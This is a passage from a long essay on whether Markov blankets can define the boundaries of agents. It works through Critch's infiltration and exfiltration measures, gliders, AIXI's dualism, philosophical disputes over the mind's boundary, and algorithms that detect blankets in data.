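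Some readers thought it was a mistake to use cells. One commenter on Lakin's work argued that physics studies objects and gives them properties, of which position is only one. On this view, the best model of a grasshopper includes its age, its hunger and its distance from patches of light, and a hop changes its properties but not its boundary. Lakin asked how an AI system would find those properties, which is a fair question for anyone who hopes to use blankets to discover agents.

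*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* accepts that no fixed set of raw measurements can form a blanket around a moving agent. It proposes building blankets from invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when the agent moves. But the invariants may depend on how the agents behave, as the paper notes in a footnote, so a program can't simply find the invariants first and then look for the agents.

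### What the free choice of variables costs

Demski first retracted the post by saying only that he no longer endorsed it. He later changed the title to say that boundaries aren't Markov blankets "unless they're non-causal", and explained that he had wrongly assumed a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's answer but thought it raised further questions about how much of the old structure one could recover.

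The main loss is that a variable chosen without regard to the causal graph may have no arrows of its own. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first may change the second. Demski wants a boundary to have this sort of causal property, and he believes Critch does too, because it lets us say which parts of the boundary are inputs and which are outputs.

Suppose someone puts a fed grasshopper in cell 4 while the original is in cell 3. The effect of this change is clear in the network of cells, but "the hunger of the grasshopper" no longer has a definite value, because there are two grasshoppers. Average skin temperature has a similar problem. A warm bath or a burned hand can raise it by a degree, with very different effects on the person. The average is a legitimate random variable, but we can't say what would happen if we raised it without saying how.

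Another commenter suggested a repair that borrows from work on abstracting causal models. It uses a simplified causal model and a map from detailed states to simplified ones. Changing the detailed world and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding change. The grasshopper's eye, brain and legs pass this test for changes that flip one of the three but fail it for changes that add a second grasshopper, so the arrows between them hold only for some interventions.

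This drawback is smaller for Critch than Demski's comments suggest. Critch's formulas need a probability distribution over histories but no causal graph, because they compare one moment with the next and time supplies the direction. If we swapped the labels on the grasshopper's eye and legs, both formulas would show leaks, just as they did when the coin machine's sensor and lamp were mislabelled. So we can still tell inputs from outputs when the variables aren't nodes in a causal graph, but we can't say in general what would happen if somebody interfered.

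### Every set has a blanket

The neuroscientist Jeff Beck defended blankets in the same discussion. He agreed that most examples in the literature use fixed blankets, but said the idea doesn't require them to be fixed. Nodes can switch between object, blanket and environment over time, so a blanket can move and exchange matter with its surroundings.

He also conceded that every set of nodes has a blanket, as in the knee-jerk network, so having one doesn't make something an object. Beck thinks the blanket's statistics, meaning the probabilities of its states over time, define the object. The blanket only shows where one could look for them.

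(Beck wrote that the blanket of a set is the intersection of its members' blankets, and another commenter produced a network of nine nodes in which this fails. The correct rule is to take the union and leave out the members. The mistake doesn't affect his point.)

This idea partly answers Wentworth's worry. A grasshopper's surface resists pressure, chirps, and pushes off from the ground when a shadow falls on it, while the surface of a patch of air the same size moves with the wind. One could follow the grasshopper from cell to cell by looking for the surface that behaves like a grasshopper's.

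However, someone still has to say which statistics make an object and how far they may change before it counts as a different one. A stone's surface has steadier statistics than a grasshopper's, and a caterpillar's statistics change completely when it becomes a butterfly. Beck also remarks that any boundary consistent with systems identification theory is a Markov blanket by definition, but this doesn't settle the question. In systems identification, engineers work out a model of a device from records of its inputs and outputs, so they need to know which signals those are before they begin.

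Philosophers who think the mind extends into the body and its tools may welcome this freedom. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark argues that the Markov property picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary in living agents, and he counts this in favour of their view. Someone who wants the mathematics to identify the agent has less reason to welcome that freedom.

### Two gliders in one picture

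Even a function of the whole state of the world may be unable to follow an agent. The standard example is the glider in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which every cell is alive or dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps, so it soon leaves behind all the cells it started in.

Biehl's *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* considers giving a glider a boundary in the obvious way, by splitting the Game of Life into two machines wired together, one for the glider and one for its environment. The parts are the same V, A, P and E that Critch uses. One problem is that the split ought to appear when the glider forms and disappear when it breaks up.

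The other problem arises even while a glider exists. Biehl draws a grid with two gliders, one at the top left and one at the bottom right, spaced so that in seventeen steps the first would turn into an exact copy of what the second is now. A function that gives the state of "the" glider at every stage of its life must work for both patterns, because each is a stage in the life of the same glider. When both are on the grid, the function has two possible outputs, and the present state doesn't determine which is correct. So no such function exists, and neither does the kind of permanent split that Critch's definition requires.

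The function could avoid this by using the past as well as the present. We point to a glider once and then follow it step by step. But somebody has to do the pointing and say which later pattern continues the earlier one, which is hard when a pattern divides in two. Biehl lists growth, replication, creation and destruction among the things that nobody has described properly for gliders. He suggests a promising approach from a branch of mathematics that describes how systems can change their wiring as they run, though he says it needs further work.

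The difficulty is less severe for animals, since two grasshoppers in a meadow always differ in some detail. But those details change, and a rule that picks out one grasshopper by its torn wing will fail if the other tears a wing too.

### Shots that nobody fires

*Lenia* (Chan, 2018) describes a relative of the Game of Life in which space, time and cell states are all continuous. Chan identified more than 400 "species" of moving or self-maintaining patterns, some of which glide, and called them fuzzy, resilient and adaptive.

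In 2024 a commenter on LessWrong proposed testing Critch's definition on worlds like this one. One neural network would translate the raw grid into viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment, and another would translate back, to ensure that no information was lost. Training would minimise infiltration and exfiltration. Another network would then learn the decision rule. The commenter suggested comparing a world of random debris with one containing a glider bred to withstand noise, to see whether infiltration and exfiltration were lower in the second. Another version would scramble the positions of the cells, so that the networks couldn't succeed just by grouping neighbours.

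The commenter later gave up on this design because it leaves open which histories of the world to train on. As in the biased coin example, infiltration depends on how likely each history is, and in a simulation someone has to choose those probabilities. The simplest choice is a world with one glider drifting through empty space from a random starting point. But so little happens there that many other ways of dividing the grid would probably leak very little too, and would count as boundaries by accident.

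Two gliders that differ only in their rims show how much the choice matters. One has a thick rim that stops any shot, while the other has a thin rim that a shot passes through within a single time step, destroying the inside. At each step a shot arrives with probability q, independently of everything else. For the thin-rimmed glider, whether a shot is about to arrive determines whether the inside will survive, so the infiltration equals the full uncertainty about the shot.

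| Probability of a shot, q | Infiltration with a thick rim (bits per step) | Infiltration with a thin rim, while intact (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In an empty world, both gliders get a perfect score. But when people call a glider robust, they mean it would stay intact if something hit it, even if nothing ever does.

Critch's four parts cover the entire world, so no hidden common cause can make the environment appear to affect the viscera when it doesn't. Infiltration above zero therefore means that some real influence is bypassing the passive boundary, but a boundary with zero infiltration may still have a hole that nothing has come through. The commenter noted that Critch's definition is already causal "in a very trivial sense", because the complete histories include every natural experiment that occurs.

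The commenter also granted that our physical world might have one true distribution that everyone could agree on. Even then, a hole that is almost never tested would barely affect the average.

### Which disturbances count?

The commenter concluded that boundaries should rest on interventions (deliberate changes to the world) and Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation, rather than on correlations in the histories. Someone who fires one shot at each glider learns which rim has a hole, however rare shots are. People do something similar in ordinary life to check whether a thing is an agent. According to *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, "we prod it and see if it evades".

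This fixes the problem with the empty world, but it requires choosing what to fire instead of choosing a distribution. If every intervention is allowed, one of them sets the whole grid to noise, and no glider survives that, just as no person survives a large enough explosion. An engineer might measure each rim by its channel capacity, the largest number of bits that any pattern of shots could send through it. The thin rim would have a capacity of one bit per step even in an empty world, but with heavy enough shots the thick rim would too.

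So the commenter restricted the interventions to those that stable mechanisms in the world could bring about. A gun that fires in random directions would count, and so would a scarce supply of food. A starting state arranged so precisely that everything later decays into noise would not, because no mechanism would produce it. The restriction saves effort, since the experimenter knows which experiments are worth running, and it excludes some irrelevant kinds of fragility. For example, one glider in a variant of Lenia falls apart if the simulation divides space or time too finely, but no mechanism inside that world could change the simulation's resolution.

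I think this is an improvement, because we only need to know which shots are possible, not how often they occur. But a gun in Lenia would itself be a pattern of cells. The only basic mechanism in Lenia is the rule that updates the grid, so anyone who lists guns and food as mechanisms has already divided the grid into things. The glider's boundary then depends on the gun's boundary. One might be able to find all the boundaries at once by looking for a division of the world in which they fit together, but the commenter doesn't say how.

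Interventions also require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is easy in a simulation, which can be run twice from the same saved state. Biehl's 2017 thesis points out that we have no access to alternative histories of the universe. A biologist can compare many similar grasshoppers, but that won't work for something unique, such as a particular country.

Rocks also remain a problem, because if a boundary is whatever survives being shot at, a rock has a better one than a grasshopper. The commenter's example suggests a stricter test. A rock that exactly fits a pipe looks as though it is trying to block it, until someone widens the pipe and the rock does nothing. DeepMind (2022) defines an agent by this kind of adaptation to changes in what its actions achieve. But this test requires first choosing which variables are the actions, and for a moving pattern in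 a grid of unlabelled cells, that is much of what we wanted to find out.

The commenter guessed that we would want two measures, one of how well a boundary blocks information and one of how well it blocks causes. The thin-rimmed glider in an empty world would score perfectly on the first and badly on the second.

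## An anvil, a drug and an identical copy: does the boundary bring dualism back?

Research on embedded agents began as a criticism of models in which an agent interacts with the world only through an input channel and an output channel. Two of Critch's four parts, the passive and active boundaries, seem to bring both channels back.

The likeness goes further than the picture. Programmers often describe an agent with two functions. An update function takes the agent's state and a new observation and returns its next state, and a policy takes the state and returns an action:

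update: Observation × S → S

policy: S → Action

The list of what a function takes in and what it returns is its type signature. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* pointed out that one can write Critch's infiltration and exfiltration formulas with these ordinary ingredients, putting the agent's state for V, its observation for P, its action for A and the state of its environment for E. One can also go the other way. If infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, and chance events on one side are independent of chance events on the other, the laws of the whole world split into a decision rule and a situation rule:

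V × A × P → Δ(V × A)

A × P × E → Δ(P × E)

The first is an agent and the second is an environment, and they meet only at A and P, just as Alexei and his video game meet only at his controller and his screen.

The commenter suspected that Critch's version was the vaguer of the two because it is less specific about timing. When two agents talk in Critch's diagram, the first agent's action reaches the second's passive boundary one step later, then the second's active boundary, then the first's passive boundary, so a reply takes at least three steps. With a policy and an update function, both agents can act at once and then read their inputs, all in one step. But the commenter later took back the claim that these functions fix the causal structure, because many causal diagrams fit the same pair of types. Two models can therefore share a type signature but differ in what causes what, so a shared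 signature doesn't prove that they share a mistake.

AIXI chooses its actions using a formula that lies outside every world it considers, so nothing in those worlds can change the formula. We can test whether Critch's definition repeats this mistake by considering influences that reach an agent other than as observations.

### The anvil

An exact blanket need not fail here as AIXI does, even though the anvil smashes it, because this can happen without any infiltration. The anvil touches the machine's casing first. If we count the casing as part of the passive boundary and keep the time step short, everything that then happens to the memory comes through the casing, which Critch's diagram allows. Only influence that skips the passive boundary counts as infiltration, whether or not it is harmful.

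The anvil's effect on infiltration depends on how it breaks the machine. Suppose we watch the faultless coin machine, whose sensor copies a coin and whose memory copies the sensor, for 100 steps, and the anvil lands after step 90. If the anvil splits the casing so that the memory copies the coin directly, infiltration is 1 bit at each of the last ten steps, for an average of 0.1 bits and a maximum of 1 over the run. If it jams the works so that the memory and the lamp stay at 0 forever, infiltration stays at the working machine's value of zero, because nobody needs to see the coin to predict a machine that never changes.

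Critch's decision rule doesn't fully solve this. Once the machine has jammed, the rule "copy the sensor" is wrong half the time, so its description error jumps. But the rule "copy the sensor unless the casing is crushed, in which case stay at 0" is right at every step and uses only the machine's own parts. By the letter of the definition, the machine follows this rule both before and after its death. The same looseness let the rock qualify, and the remedy is probably similar. The definition has to restrict which rules count, perhaps to those under which the lamp still depends on what the sensor has registered.

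Death is also a problem for Friston's steady state. If an animal faces some risk of dying every day and can never come back, the only steady-state probability distribution is one in which it is dead. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who interprets Friston's framework as a theory of mind, avoids this by treating the blanket as what makes the agent exist. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (Hohwy, 2017), he writes that when the blanket breaks down, no evidence remains for the agent's model and the agent disappears.

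None of this is elegant, but in both Friston's and Critch's accounts, unlike in AIXI, the anvil, the casing and the memory are parts of one world with one set of laws. Both accounts therefore allow a description in which the anvil changes the thing that chooses.

### The drug

Suppose someone slips a sedative into a man's coffee. He doesn't taste it, but an hour later he is thinking slowly and agreeing to things he would normally refuse. A dualist model can't represent this, because the agent's policy and update function are fixed and the world affects the agent only through observations. The modeller could treat the sedative as an unusual observation, but the agent would then reason about it as evidence, whereas a real sedative changes how a person reasons.

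Suppose we add a drug to the coin machine. At each step the drug is present with probability q, independently of everything else, and when it is present the memory records the opposite of what the sensor shows. The drug always passes through a small port to reach the memory. Infiltration is h(q), the full uncertainty about whether the drug is present, if we count the port as part of the environment, and zero if we count it as part of the passive boundary.

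| Probability of the drug, q | Infiltration if the port belongs to the environment (bits per step) | Infiltration if the port belongs to the passive boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in the label on the port. In a person, the port would be the stomach lining or the walls of the brain's blood vessels. Critch describes passive features as interpretable as perceptions, so anyone who insists on an exact blanket must say either that the man has no boundary or that he perceived the sedative. Critch's approximate version also allows a third answer, that the boundary leaked for an evening. That hardly affects the average leakage over a lifetime.

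But choosing the split with the least leakage always puts the port and every other regular way in inside the passive boundary. The definition then no longer separates being told something from being altered, because a good argument and a sedative both enter through P and change V.

In his comments on the post, Garrabrant mentioned an alternative, which is to define the perceptive part of the boundary as where the agent thinks its perceptions happen, and the active part as where it thinks it intervenes. This would help because the two parts need not cover the whole boundary, so the stomach lining can belong to it without being a sense organ. But the line between perception and interference would then depend on the agent's own opinion, and Critch wanted boundaries that do not rest wholly on that.

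### The copy

Two machines stand in separate rooms. Somebody at the factory loaded the same eight random bits into both memories, and nothing has passed between the machines since. At each step, each machine shows the first bit of its list on its lamp and moves that bit to the end of the list, so the lamps always agree.

Both of Critch's measures are zero for the first machine. Its next memory and next lamp state follow from its present memory, so information about the rest of the world doesn't help predict them, and the second machine's future likewise follows from its own memory. Friston's later definition instead compares inside and outside at a single instant. The lamp shows one of the eight bits and the other seven are in both memories, so the inside and outside share 7 bits that the boundary doesn't account for. By that definition the first machine is far from having a blanket, even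 though any influence that crosses its casing goes through its lamp.

In a version of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the two machines run the same program, and each can take £1 for itself or give £3 to the other. The dualist model treats the other machine as part of the environment, and no wire connects the rooms. Taking adds £1 whatever the other machine does, so both take and each ends up with £1, whereas each would have had £3 if both had given.

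Critch's boundary alone doesn't change this reasoning. Garrabrant agrees with Critch that an agent should think of its decisions as interventions on its boundary. But if we reach into the first room and flip the lamp by hand, the second lamp stays as it was, so we get the dualist's answer again.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, recommends giving. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of the function that both machines compute. Opponents reply that the other machine will do whatever it does, and that the first machine can always keep the extra pound. In Critch's description, an agent that follows the theory draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function and considers all of it to be "itself".

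Critch's definition allows an agent like that, because the four parts need not be regions of space. If we put both memories in the viscera and both lamps in the active boundary, infiltration and exfiltration are still zero, as they are for a boundary around one machine. By Critch's measures, both boundaries are perfect, yet an agent that draws its boundary around both machines will give and an agent that draws it around one will take.

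Critch thinks functional decision theory only moves the problem of choosing between them, because it leaves open how two algorithms could recognise, or decide, that they implement essentially the same function. His short answer is that someone must still draw boundaries in an abstract space of algorithms, to mark what counts as an algorithm's inputs, outputs, internals and externals. His examples of such a space are the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs as AIXI does, and the speed prior, which also favours fast ones.

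Adding machines show why this is hard. One prints its totals in ordinary digits and another in Roman numerals. If printing lies outside the algorithm, the two run the same function, and if it lies inside, they don't. A third machine makes mistakes with numbers above a million, so it is a copy of the first for somebody adding up a grocery bill and not for a finance ministry. In physical space, Critch's measures could at least test a proposed line by how much influence skips it. Nobody has given a comparable measure for algorithms, so here the charge of dualism seems right. The theory needs inputs and outputs, and somebody has to supply them. (Programs that search data for agents meet a related ambiguity, and can merge identical machines into one.)

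### A split that can turn out wrong

AIXI's designer specifies where the input channel is, and no hypothesis AIXI considers can contradict this. A boundary in Critch's sense is a claim about a world whose laws don't mention boundaries, and the claim can be false, as it was when we swapped the labels on the coin machine's sensor and lamp. Most of the defence against the charge of dualism depends on this difference.

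As the search for the grasshopper's skin showed, somebody proposes the split, and the laws of motion determine only how much it leaks. Defenders sometimes make the stronger claim that the boundary is found rather than assumed, which goes too far.

The defence is stronger when it says that a boundary can hold by degrees. One commenter asked Critch about a baby, which has no boundaries just before conception and full ones by perhaps age 10, 15 or 20, and about a dying person who loses agency over several years. A dualist model cannot describe a partial agent, but a leak measured in bits can grow or shrink gradually. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) similarly changes active inference by treating the separation between inside and outside as graded and different from place to place. The free energy principle then becomes a local property of regions through which information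 passes well, and the theory can cover weakly bounded agents and cognition spread over several systems. But a graded boundary still separates a particular inside from a particular outside, even when 0.05 bits leak between them.

The remaining part of the defence is that agents maintain their boundaries. In a discussion of *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, one participant remarked that rocks have clear boundaries that outlast those of living things. Another answered that a hammer blow destroys a rock's blanket, while a person would be injured but still exist, because people act on the world to keep their internal states within a certain range. Although this is doubtful as a claim about toughness, since a boulder can take many blows that would kill a person, a person's skin closes after a cut and a boulder can't repair a chip. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and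 organisms*, likewise look for the difference in autonomy, meaning that an organism has to keep producing the conditions of its own survival and may fail, a task that AIXI doesn't have.

People who study embedded agents still use the split between agent and environment. Reflective AIXI keeps its input and output channels, and *An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* separates the agent from the external world.

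Garrabrant's position removes more of the dualism than these replies do. He thinks the boundary belongs to both the agent and the environment, so there is no gap between them for a channel to cross. He also thinks the theory does not yet need to treat the two sides differently, though it does need to track the two directions of information flow separately. Critch's measures already have this symmetry, since exchanging V with E and A with P turns the formula for infiltration into the formula for exfiltration. So if a woman has a perfect boundary, the rest of the universe has one too, with her actions as its perceptions. Only the condition about decisions distinguishes her from the rest. The two formulas do not require the inside and the outside to differ in kind, as Descartes thought mind and matter did.

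A complete theory of agents would have to break the symmetry somewhere, because people want to know which side is choosing. Garrabrant's point is that this should come later, because a theory that assumes the difference between the sides from the start can't explain it.

### Sealed in, or spread out

Philosophers of mind have a parallel dispute in which both sides use Markov blankets. Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* starts from the theory that the brain's only function is to reduce the error between the sensory input it predicts and the input it gets. In his example, the hypothesis that someone walked past explains a footprint in the snow, and the footprint is the evidence for that hypothesis. Hohwy calls such a hypothesis self-evidencing and argues that the whole brain works this way. There must then be a boundary between what does the explaining and what it explains. He draws it around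 the brain, leaving even the rest of the body outside, and concludes that the mind is "inferentially secluded" from the world.

In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Hohwy uses a Markov blanket to define the mind's boundary and accepts that the mind cannot rule out Descartes's evil demon, who feeds it every sensation. If two different worlds would produce the same sensory input, the mind cannot tell which one it is in, and acting on the world doesn't help it tell them apart. Hohwy takes up Hans Reichenbach's example of an observer locked inside a cube with translucent walls. Birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors cast a second set on another. By frightening the birds, the observer could learn that ten shadows come from five birds, but not that the birds are real.

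Action does change the demon's job. The demon has to respond to whatever the agent does, or the agent's predictions fail and the agent eventually dies. Agent and demon end up in step, like Huygens's pendulum clocks, and the agent gets something right about the pattern of causes outside, even if it is wrong about what they are. Hohwy's *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026) extends the idea to human life in general. On its account, being an agent means seeking out sensory evidence for one's own model of oneself and the world.

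A Markov blanket alone probably doesn't imply so much seclusion. Screening off is symmetrical, so if a blanket seals the mind off from the weather, it also seals the weather off from the mind. An exact boundary can also let everything through. The coin machine's memory, for example, always holds the face that the coin showed two steps earlier. The boundary delays the information and limits it to one route, but doesn't make it unreliable. The demon scenario depends on a separate premise, that different causes can have identical effects on the senses, which would be just as troubling without Markov blankets.

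Real brains are also less sealed than Hohwy's account suggests. He places the mind's boundary at the sensory receptors, including those that monitor the inside of the body. Alcohol reaches neurons through the blood and changes how they work, regardless of the signals those receptors send.

Clark disagrees with Hohwy about how many boundaries there are. A spider's web lies outside the spider but belongs to the system that keeps it alive, and Clark sees no reason to treat a notebook differently when its owner relies on it to remember things. Hohwy had objected that the notebook would then lie outside one boundary and inside another, which would give one organism two overlapping agents. Clark answers with the example of spectacles, which help determine what evidence their wearer's brain receives but become part of the world she has to search when she loses them. He concludes that an agent is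 a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries, rather than a fixed boundary. A person contains many blankets, down to those of her cells, and which one we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, also argue for a nested boundary that sometimes includes objects in the environment. They claim that blankets provide precise criteria for where a mind ends without assuming the answer. Clark is less hopeful. He describes an experiment in which people whose faces had been stiffened with Botox read emotional sentences more slowly, which raises the question of whether the face is part of the thinking or only an input to it. Clark says that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket doesn't help answer this, because there are many blankets and the question is which of them matters.

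Clark's view avoids dualism because no single line divides a mind from its world. But it does so by letting theorists choose the line to suit their purposes, which Bruineberg and colleagues suspected they were already doing.

In *Of Bayes and Bullets*, Michael Anderson argues that Hohwy and Clark, though on opposite sides, share an "ultimately dualist" account of where information comes from. Hohwy imagines a person alone in a dark, sealed house who tries to work out what is tapping on the outside. Anderson asks who that person is supposed to be. He points out that his own skull is inside him and that he has no trouble getting at air, food or the ground. He thinks content arises only in the interaction between an organism and its surroundings.

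In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) make a complaint that applies more directly to the formalism. They argue that the free energy principle uses blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every domain, and that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. This applies less to Critch, because his labels have to match the direction of influence. But the drug in the port shows that influence can travel inwards through the passive boundary without anyone perceiving anything, so his account needs something more before "passive" can mean "perceptive".

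Enactivists, who think minds grow out of how living bodies maintain themselves, have a different objection. A cell builds its membrane from materials it takes in, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that builds it. If the process stops, the cell dissolves. Clark thinks a Markov blanket describes this arrangement very well, but many enactivists disagree, because a blanket is a statistical relation that can hold whether or not anything is producing it. The rock and the jammed coin machine support their view. Critch comes closest to the enactivists' idea with his condition that a system's decisions perpetuate its boundary, but this requires only that the boundary last, and a cell must also make its boundary.

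## Newton's cradle and other tests: algorithms that look for boundaries in data

Critch's definition can be used to score a boundary but gives no method for finding one. Other researchers have devised procedures that find a boundary from records of a system's behaviour, or that test whether part of a system is an agent.

### Labels that can change

Newton's cradle is a desk toy with five steel balls that hang in a row and just touch. If you pull back the ball at one end and let go, it stops when it hits the others, and the ball at the far end swings out. People tend to see either one pendulum that keeps changing sides or two balls that take turns. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) simulated the toy to test a program that divides a system into an object, its boundary and its environment.

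Every set of elements has a blanket, so Beck and Ramstead prefer the division of a system that gives the simplest account of how the whole system moves.

The program receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse. It assumes that a few hidden numbers drive all of these measurements. One group of numbers, s, summarises the environment, another, b, the boundary, and a third, z, the inside of the object. At each moment every element has one of three labels (external, boundary or internal), and the label determines which group its measurements depend on. The hidden numbers change according to these equations, where a prime marks the next time step and each A is a table of coefficients:

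s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

Since z is missing from the first equation and s from the last, the inside and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary. Beck and Ramstead say the two sides are therefore independent once we know the boundary's whole path. This is true if each part of the boundary responds to only one side, but their equations let any boundary number respond to both. If s pulls a number down and it rises anyway, z probably pushed it up, just as the override explained the heater switch.

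An element's label can't change from external to internal, or back, without spending at least one step as boundary. In the general version of the model, the chance that a label changes depends only on the boundary's hidden numbers. Beck and Ramstead ran a simpler version that gives each change a fixed probability, because letting the probability depend on the boundary makes the calculation harder.

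Suppose, with invented numbers, that a point on a fuse is certainly external. At each step, an external point stays external with probability 0.9 and joins the boundary with probability 0.1. A boundary point stays there with probability 0.8 and moves inwards or outwards with probability 0.1 each. The next temperature reading is 20 times as likely if the point is in the boundary as if it is external, and 100 times as likely if it is inside the flame. The point can't be inside yet, so the program compares 0.9 × 1 for external with 0.1 × 20 for boundary, which gives the boundary a probability of 0.69. If the reading after that is just as hot, the probability that the point was in the boundary at the time of the previous reading rises to 0.95.

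Finding blankets is NP-hard even when nothing moves. The number of candidates grows very fast with the number of parts, and no known method is both exact and fast for every large system. The search becomes far harder when labels can change over time. One of Beck and Ramstead's simulations has 200 points and 800 moments, and the number of ways to label them has about 61,000 digits, even if no point can jump directly between inside and outside.

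Beck and Ramstead avoid the search by writing down a model that has a blanket by construction and fitting it to the data with variational expectation maximisation. The program starts with a rough guess at the labels, uses it to estimate the hidden numbers, and uses these to recalculate the probability of each label. It alternates between these two steps, then adjusts the coefficients and starts another round. Given the hidden numbers, the labels of one element don't depend on those of any other, so the program can treat each element separately, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of elements and moments.

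The rounds are meant to raise a score called the evidence lower bound, which rewards a close fit and penalises complicated models. A run can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times on each data set and kept the highest-scoring run.

The program never checks whether the system has a good blanket, so it would return its best candidate even for data from a jar of gas. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) describes the method as finding whichever blanket the data most strongly support, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

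### Four simulations

In the cradle data, up to three balls start displaced by the same random angle, and every ball gets a small random nudge. Beck and Ramstead gave each group four hidden numbers. For comparison, they ran an older method that looks for a fixed blanket in the forces between the balls. It found a single object centred on the middle ball, whatever the cradle was doing.

The new program most often labeled whichever ball was swinging, on either side, as the object and the nearly still balls as the environment. It labeled a ball as part of the boundary only briefly, around a collision, so most of the time no ball had that label. In another common result, the still balls were the boundary, the ball that swings out on one side was the object, and the ball that swings out on the other side was the environment.

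Each answer matches a way people see the toy, but the two contradict each other. In one, the two end balls take turns being the same object, and in the other they are on opposite sides of a boundary. So the same program, given the same kind of data, can put the boundary in two different places.

For the burning fuse, Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames moving along a row of fuel grains and recorded fuel, oxidiser and temperature. They again allowed four hidden numbers per group, and let the program use up to twelve "roles", or different ways for an element's measurements to depend on its group. The roles mattered because burned and unburned fuse look very different but both belong to the environment.

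The runs with the best scores labeled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. When one flame went out at about time 120, its labels disappeared with it. Some runs with lower scores labeled the burned fuse behind the flame as the object. Friston had said in 2013 that a candle flame has no blanket, so finding one around a flame is an advance for anyone who wants blankets to cover things that exchange matter.

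Surprisingly, the flame's own hidden variables mostly tracked the heat it released and held little information about its position, which the environment's variables tracked instead. The equations treat the inside and the environment alike, so the program could swap the two labels and get the same score. The program separates a flame from a fuse, but the researcher has to decide which of them to call the object.

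The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic path with two lobes. The data were the three coordinates of a single point moving along it. The program labelled the point as object near one lobe, as environment near the other, and as boundary while it crossed between them. A single point can't have an inside and an outside at the same time, so these labels mark phases of its motion. Beck and Ramstead also interpret them as a phase transition.

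The simulated cell comes from Particle Lenia, a particle-based relative of Lenia. A random soup of particles gathers into a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating, whip-like arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed up to eleven objects, each with two hidden numbers for its inside and two for its boundary. To favour compact objects, they allowed only one role for the inside and one for the boundary. The program used five objects: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus.

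These five are the starting soup and two stages each of the membrane and the nucleus, so the program gave the same membrane a new identity when it changed shape. None of the five is the whole cell. Eight loose particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept changing labels as they moved. The labels are useful for dividing up a cell's history, but they don't show where the cell ends.

Beck and Ramstead judge the labels in all four simulations by whether they agree with what people see, rather than scoring them against a known correct answer. This is reasonable for flames and steel balls but won't help when people don't know the answer.

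They say a good label is one that helps with prediction and data compression, and they don't claim it has metaphysical significance. "Proton" is a good label because it tells us how the thing will behave without our thinking about its parts. But they admit that their fitted models can't be relied on for prediction. Linear equations treat everything nonlinear as noise, and labels with fixed chances of changing soon become uncertain without new data. With the invented numbers for the fuse, and internal points as likely to keep their label as external ones, a point last seen outside has a 51% chance of being outside ten steps later and 34% after fifty, which is about the same as guessing at random among the three labels.

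This also bears on the dispute about observers. The evidence lower bound is negative free energy, but here it is the free energy of the researcher's model of the data. Beck and Ramstead themselves distinguish between saying that things minimise surprise and saying that a label minimises the surprise of whoever uses it. In 2019, Ramstead wrote about letting biological systems carve out their own boundaries, but the 2025 paper is much closer to the view of Bruineberg and colleagues.

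### Clusters of variables

Zarncke posted *Unsupervised agent discovery* on LessWrong on 22 December 2025. His program looks for agents in five steps.

1. It filters the variables, keeping the active ones.

2. It groups the remaining variables into N clusters by how much mutual information they share.

3. It tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a leak of up to ε bits.

4. If the tests fail, it reduces N and returns to step 2.

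5. It sorts each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal, and counts everything else as external.

Zarncke tried it on a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment and reported three failures. When the controllers shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one agent. He thinks this makes sense, since agents that affect each other aren't independent and he had set ε as low as was practical. But people are mostly interested in agents that do interact, such as traders in a market. A larger ε would let more agents stay separate, but it would also let more arbitrary clusters pass.

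The program also misplaced variables that rarely change. Suppose a fire alarm is on in one record out of a thousand. Its state carries about 0.011 bits of information, so it can't share more than that with any other variable. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, the alarm would pass the test on either side of a boundary, even if it determined everything an agent did in an emergency. Zarncke avoided this by rewriting the simulation so that its variables changed more often, which isn't possible with a real building.

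In the third failure, several separate solar panels that responded to the sun in the same way came out as one agent, and the blanket test confirmed the result. Two copies of the faultless coin machine that sense the same coin show how this can happen. At any moment their two sensors hold the same toss, so they share 1 bit, while each machine's own sensor and memory hold different tosses and share nothing. Clustering by mutual information at a single moment therefore joins the two sensors before it joins a sensor to its own memory. The blanket test can't correct the mistake, because the pair of machines passes it and so does each machine alone. Someone who thinks that identical copies should decide as one might accept the result for the machines, but probably not for solar panels.

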